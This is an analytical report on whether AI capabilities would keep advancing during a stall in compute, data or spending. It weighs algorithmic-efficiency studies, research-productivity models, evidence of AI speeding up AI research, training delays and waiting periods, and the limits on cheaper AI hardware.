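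Sanderson, Foley and colleagues at the University of Chicago tested directly whether some methods help at any scale in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). They trained two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Three methods that they expected to work at every scale together multiplied efficiency by 3.5 in the smaller model and 1.8 in the larger. Two methods that they expected to need scale reduced efficiency in the smaller model and had little effect in the larger. One of these, sparse attention, which has the model compare each word with only some of the others, multiplied efficiency by 0.52 in the smaller model, roughly halving it, and by 0.96 in the larger.

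The authors conclude that language models would continue to improve if the world's computing power froze. Their results support that, but the gain that should have been independent of scale fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. They tested only two sizes, with a fixed number of training steps, which is not enough to show whether the gain would keep falling. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), a member of the team, estimated that scale-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain and called the other methods "small peanuts" by comparison.

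Josephson also reports an objection from Tom Davidson, who studies AI progress at the research group Forethought. Davidson argued that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few groups can afford training runs at the frontier. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. That reply is weaker for a stall than for tight compute caps, because in a stall the companies would still own those chips.

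Davidson has since conceded part of the point. In *Updates from METR report* (November 2026), he wrote that algorithmic progress might be much slower if training compute could not grow. He counted METR's claim that it saw no foreseeable bottlenecks as evidence against this, but METR was assessing research at Anthropic while the company's compute was still increasing. Two weeks later, Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) argued that the effect on companies' own estimates is probably small. He guesses that they measure algorithmic progress every few months. Compute grows little between measurements, so little of the measured gain can come from added scale. If so, the companies' internal figures would predict progress during a stall much better than the historical studies do, and Davidson asks the companies to publish them.

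### Whether a stall would redirect research

An appendix to the paper by Cunningham and colleagues gives the worst case for premise 2 and a reply to it. In the standard model, capability is A × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute, so capability rises as long as algorithms improve, even if compute is fixed. In the worst case, capability is T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, because a developer can exploit an algorithm only with enough compute to match. If T stays at 10 while A improves from 5, capability rises from 50 to 100 as A reaches 10, then stays at 100 however good the algorithms become.

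The reply is that researchers may have developed methods that favour large scale because they expected large scale. Cunningham and colleagues imagine a world in which people know which designs would produce superintelligence but lack the compute to run them efficiently. They suggest that we don't live in that world because nobody has a reason to look for designs that no one can use or test. By the same reasoning, researchers facing a lasting compute shortage would look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as university groups already do. Economists call this directed technical change.

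Byrnes has made a similar claim, that curbing scaling may speed up the development of better algorithms. Barnett expects researchers under a cap to run smaller experiments, abandon failures earlier and favour inventions that need less compute. Anthropic has raised the possibility of faster algorithmic progress in the current debate over limits on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, the company warned that developers under such a limit would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning and could use the time to find better ways to train.

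DeepSeek offers a partial test, because American export controls restricted its access to the best chips. It trained DeepSeek-V3 in about 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta used about 31 million, on more powerful chips, for the version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, which performed about as well or slightly worse. Scarcity may have made DeepSeek more efficient, but Josephson notes that the methods that helped it most, such as mixture of experts, work best at large scale. The company learned how to use a big training run well, not how to do without one. Its chief executive also named the chip bans, not money, as its main problem, so the shortage was hardly a benefit on balance.

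The redirection reply assumes that compute-efficient methods exist. The human brain suggests that they do, but not that anyone will find them soon. The reply also assumes that researchers will expect the shortage to last. A laboratory that expects new chips in two years may prefer to wait for them, so there could be less redirection early in a stall than later.

### If data stops growing

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han compared the contributions of data and model design to progress in pretraining. They took a representative public training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had brought a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better recipes a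 3.7-fold gain.

Patel and Han found the two kinds of improvement largely independent, so together they imply a gain of about 44-fold over six years at a fixed, small amount of compute. That is good evidence for premise 2, and the gain is much larger than Gundlach and colleagues' ablations would suggest. Gundlach and colleagues allowed at most a threefold gain for data, though they measured loss, while Patel and Han tested how well the models answered questions. However, people built the newer datasets and recipes during a boom, with growing resources, so the result does not show how fast datasets and recipes would have improved under a stall.

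The same result is less comforting about a halt in data, which would cut off the largest source of past gains. The 2019 collection contained only about 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Its successors draw on scrapes of the whole web and use trained classifiers to pick out the useful pages. Developers can't repeat either step indefinitely, because the web is finite and there is a limit to how finely they can filter it. If they keep only the best pages, they have to train a large model on the same text dozens of times, which works less well than using a bigger collection of lower average quality. For this reason, Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters less in large models. They see no particular sign that the supply of data is about to stop progress, but they did not test the main way around a shortage.

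Synthetic data is text that one model writes for another to learn from. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of the ability of the larger model it learned from while using only 3% of that model's training compute. The 3% does not include the compute used to train the larger model. Learning from a stronger model is a good way to catch up with it, but does not by itself advance the frontier.

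Reinforcement learning can provide new training data because the model generates experience as it practises. In mid-2025 Brookings was unimpressed by the gains from this method, but later measurements suggest they are substantial. Lorica reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

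Studies of pretraining do not measure gains from reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer and the Kaplan of the 2020 rule, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on this later stage. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering web text gives a one-time boost, but that developers may find it easier to increase the supply of data for later stages of training, and that AI systems could help design the exercises. Developers already spend billions of dollars on such data.

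Pretraining has not obviously stalled either. OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models in November 2026, and Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. A severe shortage of useful text should have slowed the fall. But OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, and an AI developer can generate and check new code far more easily than new history or journalism, so the figures are weaker evidence about other subjects.

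In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a simpler explanation for the acceleration. gw suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem, it could use two years of accumulated research at once, on chips that were already in place. gw treats this as the default explanation, not as established fact. If it is right, OpenAI had a small stall in pretraining, during which its researchers kept finding better methods and reinforcement learning kept improving its models. Much of the benefit to pretraining would then have arrived only when scaling resumed. That would fit both premise 2 and Gundlach's account of scale-dependent gains, but it is a mild test because OpenAI could still put compute into reinforcement learning and experiments.

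Synthetic data and reinforcement learning both use compute to make up for missing human text, so a shortage of text alone would probably slow progress only moderately. A halt in both text and compute would be much harder to get round, because developers would have to get more out of the same text and the same machines. The 2024 estimates by Ho and colleagues suggested that most past progress had been of this kind, and Cunningham and colleagues cite them as a reason to think data will not become a bottleneck. Ho now calls that finding "pretty weak evidence", because small changes to the analysis could reverse it.

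Patel and Han provide the closest thing to a measured rate of algorithmic progress when compute and data both stop growing. With text and compute fixed, they found that better recipes alone produced a 3.7-fold gain in efficiency, or about 24% a year, though this result comes from small models and leaves out reinforcement learning. At that rate, a tenfold gain would take between ten and eleven years. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated for the boom, it took a little over two years.

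## How much research can gain on a fixed stock of computers

The 24% a year that Patel and Han measured came from recipes invented while developers kept buying more chips. Researchers use most of those chips for experiments, so in a stall the computing power available for experiments would stop growing, as it would for final training runs. Charles Jones's 1995 model, a standard one in economics, describes how the pace of research depends on its inputs and gives a rough idea of how fast methods would improve after such a stall.

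### The research equation

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, apply Jones's model to AI. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, and let E be experimental compute, which researchers spend on testing ideas, as opposed to training the final model. Then

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−b) × E^l

The left side is the speed at which efficiency improves. The exponent l sets how much running more experiments helps: doubling E multiplies the speed of research by 2^l. The exponent b sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 0, a constant research effort raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. If b is 1, a constant effort adds a constant amount, so going from 10 to 11 takes as long as going from 1 to 2.

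Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to E^l / A^b. The rate rises with more experiments and falls as efficiency improves. While E grows steadily, these two effects come to balance, and A grows at l/b times the rate of E. Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate of about 0.95 for that ratio at OpenAI, which means algorithms have improved almost as fast as the compute available for experiments has grown.

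If E stops growing, nothing offsets the growing difficulty. The equation then has the solution

A(t)/A(0) = (1 + b·g·t)^(1/b)

where g is the growth rate of efficiency at the moment the stall begins. Whitfill and colleagues put recent growth at about 3.5-fold a year, which makes g about 1.25. The table gives the results for three values of b.

| | Gain in first year | Gain after ten years | Yearly growth by then | Time to a 1,000-fold gain |
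|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend, with compute still growing | 3.5-fold | about 275,000-fold | 250% | 5.5 years |
| Compute frozen, b = 0.25 | 3.0-fold | 290-fold | 35% | 15 years |
| Compute frozen, b = 0.5 | 2.6-fold | 53-fold | 19% | 49 years |
| Compute frozen, b = 1 | 2.3-fold | 14-fold | 10% | about 800 years |

Progress slows but never stops in every case with frozen compute, as the postponement argument requires. But the delay depends heavily on how far today's AI is from dangerous AI. If a tenfold gain in efficiency is enough, researchers get there in two and a half to seven years with frozen compute, compared with a little under two years if the trend continues. If they need a thousandfold gain and b is 1, the wait is about eight centuries, which is a postponement only in a technical sense.

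The starting rate matters less than b. The estimate of 3.5-fold a year has a 95% confidence interval of about 2-fold to 37-fold. But if b is 1, the ten-year gain varies only from 8-fold to 37-fold across that interval.

We have learned little about b from the boom, because steady growth reveals only the ratio l/b, and many pairs of values have the same ratio. To tell them apart, we need to know how a sudden change in compute affects the speed of research. With the ratio at 0.95, a laboratory that doubled its experimental compute overnight would speed up by 93% if b is 1, by 39% if b is 0.5 and by only 18% if b is 0.25. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easy way to find out, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the compute and the same staff. They also point out that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has taken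 ever more research effort. That is a reason to think b is well above zero, but it isn't enough to tell us which row of the table is right.

### From efficiency to the length of tasks

Because efficiency is abstract, Whitfill and colleagues translate it into METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a stated reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon for software tasks at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months. They assume that the time horizon depends only on effective compute (A multiplied by training compute). Because the horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at constant rates, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of the time horizon.

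To estimate the practical effect, they used OpenAI's forecasts of its spending to 2030, as reported by *The Information*, and assumed that hardware would keep getting cheaper at its past rate. Under these assumptions, compute stays near its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. AI that can do a month-long task with 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because the tasks AI can do that reliably are shorter to begin with, so more of the progress has to happen after compute growth slows. The projected dates are now a year old and progress has since sped up, but the finding that the hardest milestones are delayed most does not depend on those dates.

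The time horizon would keep growing even if compute stopped growing completely. Proportional growth implies otherwise only because Whitfill and colleagues leave out the period of adjustment after compute growth changes. That is reasonable while inputs grow fast, since the adjustment then takes only months, but in a full halt the adjustment never ends. The fixed-compute formula covers this case. Their data imply that a tenfold increase in effective compute lengthens the time horizon about 2.8-fold. With compute frozen, ten years of better algorithms would therefore lengthen it between 3-fold (b = 1) and 13-fold (b = 0.25). During the boom, when the time horizon doubled every seven months, a 3-fold gain took one year and a 13-fold gain took a little over two.

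Those figures depend on the assumption that a given percentage increase in compute lengthens the time horizon by the same percentage at every scale. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share their training methods and differ mainly in size, and therefore in training compute. They plotted time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales over about four orders of magnitude. After they allowed each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope for all 30 data points explained 91% of the remaining variation. This rose to 95% when they corrected for models whose size and amount of training text were out of balance.

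However, the largest models fell a little below the line. A curve that bends fitted the data slightly better (97%) and made the delays much longer. The delay for a week-long task at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven. The team does not consider the test decisive. It is also a weaker guide to 2026 because both model families date from 2024, before most developers had turned to reasoning models.

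### Adding people

Whitfill and colleagues leave researchers out of their research equation and assume that experimental compute is the only input that limits progress, partly to keep the mathematics simple. They acknowledge that this rules out runaway progress. In an appendix they relax this assumption and treat research effort as a blend of labour, with about two thirds of the weight, and compute, with one third. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

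Adding people makes little difference in a slowdown, but it might make more in a complete halt. On the same figures, a company that kept hiring at that pace with frozen compute could sustain growth in algorithmic efficiency of about 35% a year, with no gradual decline, but after ten years it would have 110 times as many employees. The blend also assumes that extra people can always make up for missing experiments, whereas Cunningham and colleagues describe the one attempt to measure this as inconclusive. If researchers already have to queue for the same machines, hiring more will not add much.

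A 110-fold increase in human researchers is hard to imagine, but AI could supply the equivalent.

### When AI does the research

Once AI systems do useful research, better algorithms make them better researchers, which helps them find still better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop becomes a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. A stall tests this because it stops the growth in those inputs.

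Their condition multiplies three numbers and asks whether the product exceeds 1:

- the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort;
- the proportional increase in research effort from one more point of AI capability;
- the points of capability gained from a given proportional improvement in algorithms.

They use 1 for the return to research, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability in points on Epoch's capabilities index. Judging by past models, effective compute has to grow about 2.7-fold to add 6.5 points. The product therefore exceeds 1 if each extra point raises research productivity by more than about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to the newer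 model had made its research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the real figure has been about 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff exaggerated, in which case the true average is even lower.

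An average over 16 points can hide a recent rise, though, and they expect that the return is rising. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) notes that the coding speed-up Anthropic's employees report rose from 1.25-fold to 4-fold in seven months. These figures should not be taken at face value, though doing so would put the return above the threshold unless the index rose by about eight points in the same months. The same update cites a METR study that found a speed-up of only 1.04-fold to 1.2-fold, although METR thinks this result is too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Coding is also only one part of research, and much of the rest is waiting for experiments to finish.

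A loop that falls short of the threshold still reduces the effect of a stall. In the fixed-compute formula, AI's contribution to research has the effect of lowering b, because each improvement in algorithms adds some research effort. At 9% a point, a b of 1 would fall to roughly 0.4, and ten years of frozen compute would yield a gain of about 80-fold instead of 14-fold. At 15% a point, b falls to zero and algorithms keep improving at 3.5-fold a year indefinitely. The stall then removes only the contribution that growing training runs used to make.

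Above the threshold, the effective b is negative and growth speeds up. Suppose each point added 19%, a quarter more than the threshold, and b was originally 1. Researchers with frozen compute would reach a 1,000-fold gain in about 2.6 years, compared with about 2.5 years for better algorithms and bigger training runs together at their historical rates. In that case, freezing compute would barely delay progress, and premise 2 would hold more strongly than most defenders of the postponement argument need.

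### Reasons the loop might weaken in a stall

The argument so far treats the three numbers as constants, but a stall would probably reduce at least two of them. AI systems that do research need chips, as experiments do. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A company can add both agents and experiments while its total compute is growing, but with a fixed stock, giving more chips to one leaves fewer for the other. If scale-dependent improvements are as important as Gundlach and colleagues believe, each advance in algorithms would also add fewer points of capability than the historical figure of 6.5 implies.

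AI may also speed up only some of the work. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that divides its resources between two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If the two start out using equal resources and AI reduces its half to nothing, the whole system becomes only twice as efficient. They expect such "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stops at the part AI cannot help with. AI can most easily automate work whose results a program can check, such as making code run faster on a given chip, but some of this work has little room for improvement. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

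In *AI Takeoff* (2026), the LessWrong user ronbodkin tries to quantify this with a variant of the AI Futures Project's model. It separates the skill of picking experiments that will still work at large scale from the skill of judging whether a measured gain is worth having. The second skill is much harder to check. If AI improves equally fast at both, in the model it outperforms top experts across the board by June 2027. If it improves at the second skill only a sixth as fast, the date moves to February 2029. Both dates assume that compute keeps growing by about 180% a year. Changing this one parameter, the relative rate of improvement, moves the date by twenty months, and nobody has measured it, which is a fair indication of how uncertain the loop's strength is.

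The AI Futures Project's model used to let a new method improve the existing AI immediately. Lifland and colleagues changed it so that a developer first has to train a model with the new method, and found that this made very fast accelerations less likely. If compute is frozen, that training also has to share the existing computers with the developer's other work.

### Evidence that AI is already speeding up research

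The best direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal performance data, training compute, staffing figures and surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

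The estimate of "twice as fast" ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other developers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a comment thread that is still being updated, offers another explanation for Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. The acceleration that came with reasoning models in 2024 was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models show no such change until late 2025, and then a very similar one. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reasoning training may simply have reached Anthropic a year late. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 speed-up, because they were not good enough. If this is right, Anthropic's acceleration is a one-time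 gain from a single method, and a feedback loop had little to do with it. METR's account leaves some room for this, since it gives other factors a larger role than AI assistance in late 2025 and AI assistance the larger role only afterwards.

METR is confident that *faster* growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. But compute at Anthropic was still growing throughout, and steady growth can be necessary for an acceleration without causing it.

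The most useful thing to know about a stall is how much AI can learn from each experiment. If AI needed only half as many experiments as human researchers to learn the same things, the effect in the research equation would be the same as doubling E. At b = 1, this would raise the ten-year gain from 14-fold to about 25-fold.

A single improvement of that size helps modestly, but continuing improvement would help much more. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If AI's efficiency with experiments rose that fast during a stall, research would hardly suffer from the lack of new chips. Such gains during a boom would not show that they could continue in a stall, because in a boom developers make each better model while their compute is growing.

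The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss is harder to interpret. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham date the start of the faster fall to February 2026. AI assistance is one possible cause, but gw thinks OpenAI also scaled up several times in quick succession. If so, some of the fall came from added compute and would not have happened in a stall. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad capability indices show no matching break in trend. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, which pretraining loss does not measure.

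AI is very likely speeding up research at the frontier, but the evidence doesn't settle whether the loop has passed the threshold. No developer has yet run the loop on a fixed stock of chips.

### Halts that leave research running

Some halts apply to large training runs but not to experiments. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying its next pretraining run by six weeks while other research continued. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

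Six weeks of delay amount to three days because pretraining is a small part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments took the rest. Researchers keep finding better methods during a delay, and the postponed run uses them all when it starts. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a proposal for regulating AI companies, calls this backlog an "algorithmic overhang" and gives it as a reason not to make developers delay training. A text shortage that held up only pretraining would have much the same effect as Anthropic's delay.

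annawang would restrict the use of new models instead. Under a waiting period, a company may train a more capable model but may not use it for research until a fixed number of days have passed. Amodei proposed 60 to 90 days as a legal requirement, and Anthropic is trying 14 days voluntarily. This interferes with the loop itself, because AI researchers always have to work with a somewhat older model.

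Lifland estimated the effect of both periods, and so did Gould and Bostock (2026) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. The table uses Gould and Bostock's figures for artificial superintelligence (ASI) and Lifland's for the rest.

| Restriction | Milestone | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | AI research fully automated | about 2 weeks |
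| 14-day waiting period | Nearly all white-collar work automated | about 4 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | AI research fully automated | about 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Nearly all white-collar work automated | 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The two sets of estimates agree well. The later milestones are delayed by more than the waiting period, because weaker AI researchers take longer to produce the next model, which then starts its own wait later. The delay is still only about twice the waiting period because, as Gould and Bostock explain, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. However, the agreement is weaker support than it looks, because both sets rely on the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and would share any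 error in it. Lifland also generously assumed that the longer waiting period would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model.

These estimates assume that new chips keep arriving, so they aren't forecasts for a general stall. They do show that a halt achieves little if research continues. Amodei had argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not gain that much time. Lifland would prefer to cap the compute that companies may use for AI research, which is the E in the research equation.

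## How much cheaper AI hardware can still become

A cap on research compute would hold E in the research equation constant, but a halt in spending would not if premise 3 is true and hardware keeps getting cheaper.

### The trend to the end of 2025

For each quarter since 2023, Epoch AI divided the combined computing performance of the AI chips sold by what buyers paid for them. After inflation, performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Comparing two Nvidia chips over a longer period gives the same rate. The GB300, first sold in 2025, costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016, but it calculates about 200 times as fast. A dollar therefore buys about 37 times as much calculation as it did nine years earlier.

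Price-performance improved unevenly. It rose by only 6% a year from the start of 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300. Someone looking at the figures in mid-2024 could easily have concluded that hardware progress was over.

Epoch multiplies each chip's peak speed by the number of bits in the numbers it works on, so a 4-bit operation counts a quarter as much as a 16-bit one. A chip therefore doesn't score higher just because it uses shorter numbers. But peak speed is what a chip would achieve if data always arrived on time, which it seldom does.

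The table shows how long a fixed yearly budget takes to buy ten times and 200 times as much calculation.

| Yearly improvement in price-performance | Ten times as much | 200 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | 24 years | 56 years |
| 1.2-fold | 13 years | 29 years |
| 1.4-fold | 7 years | 16 years |
| 1.49-fold (Epoch's estimate) | 6 years | 13 years |

Suppose that price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year, which is slightly cautious. Under a frozen budget, compute for experiments would grow at about the same rate once developers had replaced their old chips. With the ratio of 0.95 that Whitfill and colleagues used for OpenAI, growth in algorithmic efficiency would then settle at about 1.38-fold a year instead of fading towards zero. Together, the hardware and algorithmic gains would increase effective compute about 1.9-fold a year, or tenfold in three and a half years.

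### Prices in 2026

Epoch's series stops at the end of 2025, and several prices rose in 2026. AI chips need large amounts of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369% higher than a year before, while shipments had grown by only about 4%. The average price was therefore about 4.5 times as high as a year before.

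The market research firm TrendForce estimated that DRAM contract prices rose about 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third, according to 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026). By November, the firm expected the increases to shrink to 0–5% a quarter by late 2027 but did not forecast a fall, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

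TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory accounts for 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and will account for 68% in 2027, when their total capital spending will be 50% higher. On those figures, the companies will spend about 9% less on everything else in 2027 than in 2026.

Rents for AI chips rose too. The H100 went on sale in 2022, and a chip that old would normally be losing value. But 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported that its rent had risen 22% in a month, to $3.28 an hour, because companies could not get enough of the newer models. Such figures are rough. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found a median advertised rate of $3.53, compared with $2.74 in one index of what customers were paying.

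Then rents began to fall. At the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026) relays that report's finding that multi-year rents for some of the most advanced Nvidia chips had dropped 30% to 40% within weeks. It attributes the drop to a new American export rule, which left chips without their foreign customers, and to more expensive credit and delays in building data centres. 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis measured a smaller fall of 10% in November and attributed it to new supply, not weaker demand. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents AI chips both to and from others, replied that only groups of fewer than about 5,000 chips without fast connections were getting cheaper, and that rents for large, well-connected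 clusters were still rising sharply.

The trend has probably been interrupted for buyers. But when the price of memory rises 4.5-fold and the quantity hardly changes, most of the extra money becomes profit for manufacturers. The boom caused the shortage behind this increase and a stall would relieve it, so 2026 prices are poor evidence against premise 3.

### Where the gains come from

Hardware gets cheaper for several unrelated reasons, and some of them work only once.

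| Source of gain | How it lowers the cost of calculation | Repeatable? |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller transistors | More circuits fit on each silicon wafer | Yes, but recent steps save little |
| Lower number precision | Shorter numbers need less circuitry and memory | Hardly, since chips already use 4 bits |
| Specialised design | Designers leave out circuits that AI does not need | Mostly once |
| Memory and packaging | Data travels a shorter distance or over a wider path | Several times, with growing difficulty |
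| Larger production runs | Manufacturers learn, and spread fixed costs over more chips | Yes, but slowly if output is flat |
| Supplier margins | Competition pushes prices towards production cost | Once |

*Defying Moore*, an analysis in *Communications of the ACM*, shows that the first of these now contributes less than it did. Chip manufacturers name each generation of their manufacturing process after a length in nanometres. A transistor from a 3-nanometre process costs half as much as one from a 12-nanometre process, but nearly all of that saving came before the step from 5 to 3 nanometres, which lowered the cost by only 4% and did not reduce the power a transistor uses.

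The analysis also estimates how much faster AI runs when a chip moves to smaller transistors. It divides the running time into three shares, according to whether the chip is held up by arithmetic, by data arriving from memory or by other delays:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (arithmetic share ÷ a + memory share ÷ m + delay share ÷ d)

Moving from 12-nanometre to 3-nanometre chips fits about 6.7 times as many arithmetic circuits in the same area, and each runs about 2.2 times as fast, so arithmetic becomes about 14.5 times as fast. Memory bandwidth does not depend on transistor size, so memory work gets no faster. A typical language model spends 64% of its time on arithmetic, 26% on memory and 10% on other delays. With the other delays also shortened, the whole job runs at best 2.9 times as fast, whereas three generations of Moore's law, the historical doubling of transistors per chip about every two years,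 would suggest 8 times. Even infinitely fast arithmetic with no other delays would give only 3.8 times, because the time spent waiting for memory would remain.

When the team compared two real Nvidia chips, the formula matched measurements fairly well, predicting a 2.3-fold speed-up for one language model against a measured 2.1-fold. But it isolates the effect of smaller transistors, and new chips usually have faster memory as well. The team also modelled a chip called Galileo, built on the old 12-nanometre process but specialised for AI, and found that it could outperform Nvidia's 7- and 5-nanometre chips, which would help anyone without access to the newest factories.

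Gains from specialisation are also limited. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) divides the H100's 80 billion transistors by the number of 16-bit operations it performs in each clock cycle, which gives about 148,000 transistors per operation. A bare 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800. If a third of the chip serves 16-bit arithmetic, the overhead is roughly tenfold. Designers can't remove all of it, because a chip also needs circuits to fetch data and direct the work, so further specialisation would probably yield less than a tenfold improvement.

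Lower precision has brought large gains because the circuitry in a simple multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits. In theory, going from 16 bits to 4 makes the multiplier sixteen times smaller. But 4 bits can be halved only twice more, and models lose accuracy with each reduction.

Gains from larger production runs depend on cumulative output. If a factory has made the same number of chips every year for ten years, it needs another ten years to double its total, and twenty more to double it again. When demand is flat, the manufacturer keeps learning, but each further gain takes longer.

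Chipmakers' profit margins would probably shrink fastest in a stall. In Epoch's data, Google's TPU v6e gives 2.5 times as much calculation per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Part of the difference is Nvidia's profit, since Epoch prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and Nvidia's at what customers pay. If weak demand forced Nvidia to sell closer to cost, a fixed budget would buy more calculation without any technical progress.

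### The physical limits

Physics limits how much calculation a joule of energy can provide. The best-known limit concerns the erasing of information, and the physicist Rolf Landauer derived it in 1961. A bit can be 0 or 1. To erase it is to set it to 0 whatever it was before, so that two possible states become one. The entropy of a system is k ln W, where W is the number of equally likely states and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Erasure therefore lowers the bit's entropy from k ln 2 to k ln 1, which is zero. The second law of thermodynamics does not let total entropy fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. At temperature T, that takes a quantity of heat

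heat per erased bit ≥ kT ln 2

At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Conventional chips can't get close to the Landauer limit. A transistor that used so little energy to switch would often flip by accident, because random thermal motion has about as much energy. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu therefore allow between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch, or roughly ten to 350 times the limit. They also estimate that even a very lean design has to switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors for each 4-bit operation. At the middle of both ranges on a logarithmic scale, the energy needed for switching alone would limit a chip to about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per joule.

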